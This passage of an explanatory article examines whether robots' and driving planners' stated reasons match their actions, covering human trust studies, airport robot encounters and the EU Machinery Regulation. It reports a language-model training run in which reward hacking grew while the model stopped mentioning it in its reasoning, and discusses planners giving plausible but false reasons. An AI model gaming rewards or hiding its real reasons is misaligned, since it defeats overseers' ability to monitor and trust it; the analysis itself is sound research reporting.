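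Some failures were obvious from comparing the text with the path. In a scene with an added cyclist, the planner rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but steered without slowing down.

None of the planners had seen AI-generated images in training, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results only as a rough indication. The planners also did not control a moving car in these tests, so they never had to handle the consequences of their own mistakes.

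### The risk of rewarding the right words

A planner rewarded for consistency can earn the reward either by following its stated plan or by writing whatever fits the path it was going to take anyway. Both would improve its scores on the checks.

Training a model on how its reasoning looks can also make the reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which concerns a language model, not a robot. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model and that put pressure on the model's written reasoning, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training had no access to the reasoning,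 the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning is the likely cause.

Pinocchio's reward doesn't penalize the planner for disclosing anything. The greater risk is that the planner will learn to give a reason that always sounds right, such as a cyclist who really is there, and omit the reason that actually drove its decision.

### The explanations people trust

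In *A tale of two explanations* (2019), Edmonds, Gao and colleagues tested how people react when they can see part of a robot's actual decision process. Their robot had learned to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from 64 human demonstrations recorded with a force-sensing glove. It chose its actions by combining a symbolic planner with a haptic model. The planner had learned which sequences of actions open bottles, such as grasp, push, twist and pull. The haptic model, a neural network, predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper.

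The researchers had the robot try each of five bottles 31 times with both components and with each one alone. The combination did significantly better than either component. The two components did about equally well alone overall, but the haptic model did better on a bottle that the robot had to pinch in the right places.

They then divided 150 people into five groups and showed them videos of the robot's successful and failed attempts to open a bottle. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw a live display of the symbolic planner's steps, the forces on the gripper, or both. The last group read a short summary after each video. One summary, for example, listed the robot's key actions as three pushes and three twists of the cap.

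People then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. These ratings measure trust in the robot's ability, not belief in its explanation. Ratings were higher with the symbolic display (p = 0.027) and the combined display (p = 0.019) than with no explanation. The force display and the written summary made no significant difference.

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the explanations that best foster trust don't necessarily come from the components that contribute most to performance. They cite the haptic model, which was important for difficult bottles but didn't earn significantly more trust when people saw only its display. This conclusion is easy to exaggerate, because the combined system performed best and people who saw the combined display gave the highest ratings. The difference in trust between the symbolic and force displays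 also wasn't significant, so the study doesn't show that people trusted one more than the other. Correcting for multiple comparisons across the ten possible pairs of groups would also make the individual trust results nonsignificant.

The study shows how a faithful explanation can be incomplete. The symbolic display reported actual steps from a planner that helped choose the robot's actions, but it left out the forces, which may have determined the next action on a difficult bottle.

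In a second test, everyone watched the robot without any explanation and predicted its next action from eight options. People who had seen the symbolic or combined display, or had read the summary, predicted better than those who had seen no explanation (p = 0.036 for the summary). The summary apparently taught people something about the robot's behavior without making them trust the robot more.

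### Belief and faithfulness together

None of the experiments described so far compares how truthful people think a robot's stated reason is with how accurately it reflects the robot's decision. Wu's and Foutter's teams tested models but didn't ask the public whether they believed the text. The experiments on belief used scripted statements or didn't test what had caused the robot's behavior. The experiment with meaningful and random explanations from a classifier comes closest, but it measured trust, not whether people thought the explanations were true.

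Researchers could run such a study with a driving model. They could edit the scenes and the written reasoning to find out which reasons affected what the car did, then show people clips of the car with its stated reasons and ask, "Is this why it slowed down?" People would probably notice if a car said it would slow down and then sped up. They would have much more trouble with the car that gave the cyclist as its reason, because the reason was sensible and the car acted on it. People also sometimes go along with a robot whose reason contains no information.

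Edmonds and colleagues' prediction test suggests how people might eventually catch an unfaithful reason. Someone who believes that the car slows down for cyclists will expect it to slow down for the next one, even when there are no brake lights ahead. If it doesn't, and they remember the explanation, they have a reason to doubt it.

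## Talking machines in public and at work, and what EU law requires

People in experiments have agreed to deal with a robot, or at least to read about one, but travelers who come across a cleaning robot in an airport have not. They are on their way to a gate or a toilet and usually have only a few seconds to work out what the robot is doing.

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analyzed six hours of video of two such robots at a large European airport. The robots, one chest-high and the other hip-high, cleaned floors autonomously during the day while staff watched them. The researchers closely studied 40 encounters, including some that went wrong, some that went smoothly, and others that seemed especially unusual or typical. These encounters therefore show what kinds of trouble occur, but not how often.

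### Robots that stop without saying why

In one encounter, a couple and a mother with her child are crossing a hall when a robot stops in front of them. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way by the time they got there. They stop too, and for a few seconds nobody moves. The robot gives no sign of what it will do next. When the people start to walk around it, the robot almost at once sets off into the path of the mother and child, and she has to pull the child along, nearly at a run, to get past.

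People can't tell whether a robot that has stopped is letting them go first or is stuck, which Brown and colleagues call the *halting problem*.

A spoken message from the robot might have helped, but only if it matched what the robot did next. If the robot had been designed to say "After you" whenever it stopped near people, it would have broken that promise within seconds, and the mother would have been worse off for believing it. For such a message to be useful, the robot needs a plan to give way and has to stick to it until people have passed.

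In another encounter, the robot heads for a gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They step apart to let it through, but it stays where it is, wiggling slightly from side to side. The second person makes more room. The robot then turns and goes around the queue, so the third person has to move out of its way.

Beyond the queue there was only the café counter, so this robot had no good reason to go that way. If it had said "Excuse me, may I come through?" and people had stepped aside, a researcher counting how many did so would still have recorded a success. The table-carrying experiments avoided this problem because the researchers had decided in advance that the robot's way was better.

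Some of the problems had little to do with communication. One robot kept cleaning in front of a busy toilet entrance and drove between travelers and their bags. If it had said "I'm cleaning the floor," the explanation would have been accurate and faithful, but people would still have wanted it to clean somewhere else.

Brown and colleagues weren't trying to evaluate the robots, and they acknowledge that the delays were short and that the robots mostly avoided collisions. Staff considered the robots a success, but the cleaners also had to supervise and sometimes rescue them. When one robot got stuck in a crowd of passengers leaving a plane, a supervisor had to drive it away by hand. The passengers only needed to know which way the robot was going, but the supervisor could also have used an explanation of why it was stuck.

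### Asking people to move

*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel et al., 2021) compares ways for a robot to get people to do what it asks when their goals conflict with its own. It reports two online studies, one about robots in public places and one about robots in private spaces.

Positive and neutral strategies were acceptable to people and more effective than using no strategy. Commands and threats were the exceptions, and could provoke *reactance*, the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting one's freedom. At the table, by contrast, everyone in the command group did what the robot asked. The wording may partly explain the difference. "Let's rotate the table clockwise" is a fairly polite suggestion. Babel and colleagues presumably had blunter orders in mind, since they grouped commands with threats as negative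 strategies.

The studies also found that in public settings, politeness and trust predicted whether people accepted a strategy, while interpersonal power predicted whether they complied. A robot could therefore get people to move by using a strategy they resent. But the studies were done online, and someone rushing to a closing gate might respond differently.

A delivery robot could start with a gentler signal than speech. NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes a robot that responds to a blocked path first with soft beeps and subtle lights, then with movements that clarify its intention, and finally with a short, polite on-screen message asking people to step aside or move an object. In tests, people were more willing to help when they were the obstacle themselves. That makes sense, since someone in the way can fix the problem by taking a step and may feel some responsibility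 for it. The tests took place in an "airport-like" setting, so they don't show how the robot would do in a crowd of real passengers.

The same laboratory has also given a test robot separate behaviors for yielding and for stepping forward, a distinction the mother and child at the airport couldn't make.

Some people won't deal with a talking robot. *In the Wild HRI Scenario* reports that when a Tiago robot approached office workers who hadn't been told to expect it, thirteen refused to interact with it. One put his headphones back on, and two others looked at it while it talked. A woman who was very busy went to the researchers' office to ask whether she had to take part. In one office, people were very angry to find the robot in their doorway.

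These people were busy or uninterested, or didn't want the robot there. None of their reactions suggests that they thought it was saying something false. Most such people never sign up for laboratory studies.

People may also fail to respond because they didn't catch what the robot said. In *Guide robots’ acceptance in organizations*, users and managers of robots that guide visitors reported that the robots' speech could sound unnatural or be hard to hear in noisy places. The robots also spoke and understood languages other than the major ones poorly. An airport robot would face both problems, and a planner like the one used at the table would incorrectly treat a traveler who didn't understand the robot as stubborn.

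*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) used video of 274 interactions with two trash barrel robots in a large public space, and interviews with 65 individuals or groups. It found that people responded to the general idea of robots as well as to these two robots and their behavior. Someone may therefore refuse a robot's request to step aside, however it is worded, because they don't think the robot should be there.

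### What a driverless car could tell a pedestrian

Driverless cars have the halting problem too. In earlier research, Brown's team used videos from social media to study self-driving cars in real traffic. Some appeared to be waiting for another car, then started to move just as its driver did. Both could then get stuck because it was unclear who would go first.

A display on the outside of a car could tell a pedestrian what the car is doing ("Stopping") or give a command ("Walk"). These messages can fail in different ways. If the car shows "Stopping" and then speeds up, a pedestrian who is watching it has some chance of noticing in time.

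"Walk" can be bad advice even if the car stops as planned, because a cyclist may be overtaking it on the far side. Showing "Walk" responsibly would require knowing that the whole crossing is safe, whereas showing "Stopping" requires knowing only what the car is going to do. "Stopping" also leaves the decision to the pedestrian, who may be able to see the cyclist. But a child or a hurried adult could easily take "Stopping" to mean it is safe to cross.

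Either display could become more dangerous as it gets more reliable. Someone who has seen it be right every day for a year has less reason to keep watching the car and is less likely to notice when the display is wrong.

Passengers inside a driverless vehicle may need instructions as well. In *Robots as Hosts in Autonomous Buses*, people took two short rides on a bus hosted by either a Furhat robot, which they could see and talk to, or a voice from the ceiling. They asked the robot more questions than the voice, but they were divided over which they preferred, and their questionnaire answers about the two didn't differ significantly. In interviews, passengers said they felt more secure with a human operator and doubted that the robot would have authority in an accident or if another passenger became aggressive.

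This doubt is about whether people would obey the robot, which is separate from whether they would believe it. Passengers might well believe a robot that says an ambulance is coming, even if an aggressive passenger ignores its request to sit down.

### How field encounters differ from laboratory ones

Time pressure is less severe in an airport than it was in the table-tennis experiment. The mother and child stood in front of the robot for several seconds, long enough to hear a short sentence but not to check a reason or ask a question. They needed to know immediately whether to go, so "I'm waiting for you to pass", if true, would have been more useful than an explanation of the robot's sensors.

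Unlike the person carrying the table, bystanders don't share the robot's goal. A traveler gains nothing when a robot cleans a particular patch of floor. Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025) use delivery robots on UK streets to explore other ways of describing "collaboration" between robots and people. The word seems too strong when a person is only trying to get past a working robot.

Still, people often help robots they have no obligation to help. Brown and colleagues cite a study from Tallinn in which passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in the snow. According to the study, they helped partly because the robots were cute. The people in the café queue also made room without being asked, even though they had a good claim to the space.

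Brown and colleagues chose an airport partly because most passengers meet a particular robot only once and have to rely on general expectations. Unlike the people in the building-search experiment, these passengers can't learn how reliable the robot's statements are. The cleaners work with the robots every day, so they would soon notice if one kept saying "After you" and then driving off.

People who meet a robot often can also find a truthful message less welcome. A passenger might be glad to hear "I'm turning left" once, but someone working at the café would hear it all day. People who meet a robot often may learn to take advantage of it, as some participants did in the hallway experiment. In early observations of robots in public, children found they could play with a robot's sensors.

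Field studies aren't completely natural either. In *Behavioral Assessment of a Humanoid Robot When Attracting Pedestrians in a Mall*, a notice told shoppers they were entering an experiment and being recorded on camera. The researchers acknowledge that this may have led some people to break off their encounters with the robot. Brown's team, carrying cameras and signs, walked near the airport robots, which may have made people more patient or more likely to stare.

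### What the Machinery Regulation says

From January 2027, European Union law will require some robots to tell the people who work with them what they are about to do. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet to sell machines in the EU. One of these, in section 1.1.6(g) of Annex III, concerns machines that have "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy.

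Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to do two things:

- respond to people adequately and appropriately, for example through words, gestures or movement
- communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why".

The second duty calls for a statement of intention and a reason. The driving simulator's message "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" has both, but "I think I know the best way of doing the task" would fit the duty poorly.

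A screen could satisfy the clause, so the robot doesn't have to speak. The words "where relevant" also give manufacturers some room to argue that a message would be useless or distracting, as it might be with a robot as fast as the one in the table-tennis experiment.

The clause is in a section on ergonomics, whose purpose is to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. This counts against a robot that announces everything it does, since a worker might have to listen to it for eight hours a day.

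### Which machines and people it covers

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" in either of its lists of definitions, but elsewhere it uses the term for safety systems that rely on machine learning. A robot that keeps learning during use seems clearly to qualify. It is less clear whether the clause covers a robot whose neural network was trained once by the manufacturer and then left unchanged. The planner at the table is harder still to classify, because it revised its estimate of the person but always followed the same policy.

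The regulation also excludes many of the machines discussed so far.

| Machine | Does the Machinery Regulation cover it? |
|---|---|
| Airport cleaning robot | Yes, though the clause applies only if its behavior counts as self-evolving |
| Factory robot working beside people | Yes, with the same condition |
| Driverless car | No, if EU rules on motor vehicles cover it, though machinery mounted on it can still count |
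| Robot vacuum cleaner for the home | Probably not, because the regulation excludes household appliances that come under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment |
| Robot built for temporary use in laboratory research | No |
| Robot built for the police or military | No |

A general-purpose household robot is a harder case than a vacuum cleaner, because its manufacturer would first have to determine whether it counts as a household appliance.

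The clause also says that a machine must respond appropriately to "people" but must communicate its plans and reasons only to "operators." The regulation defines operators as those who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The airport's cleaning staff are operators because they run the robots. The mother and child and the people in the café queue are not, so the clause doesn't entitle them to hear why the robot stopped.

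Someone who helps a robot carry a table falls somewhere in between. They are moving the table rather than the robot, but they also help steer the load, so a manufacturer would have trouble arguing that they aren't helping to operate the machine.

Other parts of the regulation give bystanders some protection. It calls anyone who is at least partly in a zone where a machine could endanger them an "exposed person". If the operator can't make sure the danger zone is empty, and the machine can't prevent itself from starting while someone is there, the machine must give a warning sound or light before it starts. People must then have time to get away or stop it from starting. Manufacturers must also take account of the psychological stress that a machine may cause when it shares a space with people without working with them directly. A designer could reasonably decide that a robot should tell bystanders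 where it is going, even though the clause on explanations doesn't require this.

### When it applies

The clause applies from 20 January 2027. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market before then in line with the older Machinery Directive can stay on sale, including robots that explain nothing.

CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027, but the request didn't cover explanations. In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI changed how the EU's AI law applies to machinery. A Northern Ireland Assembly document about the change still gives 20 January 2027 as the Machinery Regulation's starting date.

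EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the change should spare manufacturers from having to assess the same AI safety component under two laws. Requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the Machinery Regulation. The European Union has told the Commission to add them to Annex III, which also contains the clause on explanations, through rules that should apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the effect of these rules will depend on what the Commission writes. They could include more detail on how a machine should explain its decisions, but the plan does not specifically guarantee this.

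### No test of whether the reason is true

The clause requires a machine's communication to be comprehensible. It doesn't specify how to test whether the stated reason is true, or what should happen if the machine announces one action and then does another. If a cleaning robot says "I'm stopping to let you pass", the message is easy to understand even if the robot has actually stopped because it lost track of where it is.

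A manufacturer could therefore try to satisfy the wording by scripting sentences, or by having a neural network generate plausible text that has no effect on what the robot does. Some false statements might break other requirements. For example, a robot that told a maintenance worker it would stay still and then moved its arm might well break the rule against unexpected starts. But a false reason for a harmless movement would be much less likely to attract attention.

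Official guidance may eventually help. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the compliance software company IBF Solutions, says that the Commission had made four chapters of its guide available by November 2026. They cover cybersecurity and control systems, seating, vibration, and overhead power lines. The chapters on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still in progress. The finished guide won't be legally binding, but manufacturers are likely to study it closely.

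The regulation does require one kind of record that could help expose a false reason. For machines with self-evolving behavior, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on how safety software makes safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. If the airport robot claimed to have stopped out of courtesy, this record might show that its emergency brake had been triggered. The record would be less useful for checking why the robot chose to clean beside the café, since that isn't a safety decision. If the software uses a neural network, a record of its inputs and outputs also wouldn't necessarily show which input affected the output.

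Only a national authority can request this data, and only to check that the machine meets the requirements of Annex III. Those requirements include the clause on explanations, so an inspector could arguably use the data to question what a robot told its operators. A cleaner who suspects that the robot's explanations are wrong has no right under this provision to see the data, and would have to rely on watching what the robot does next.
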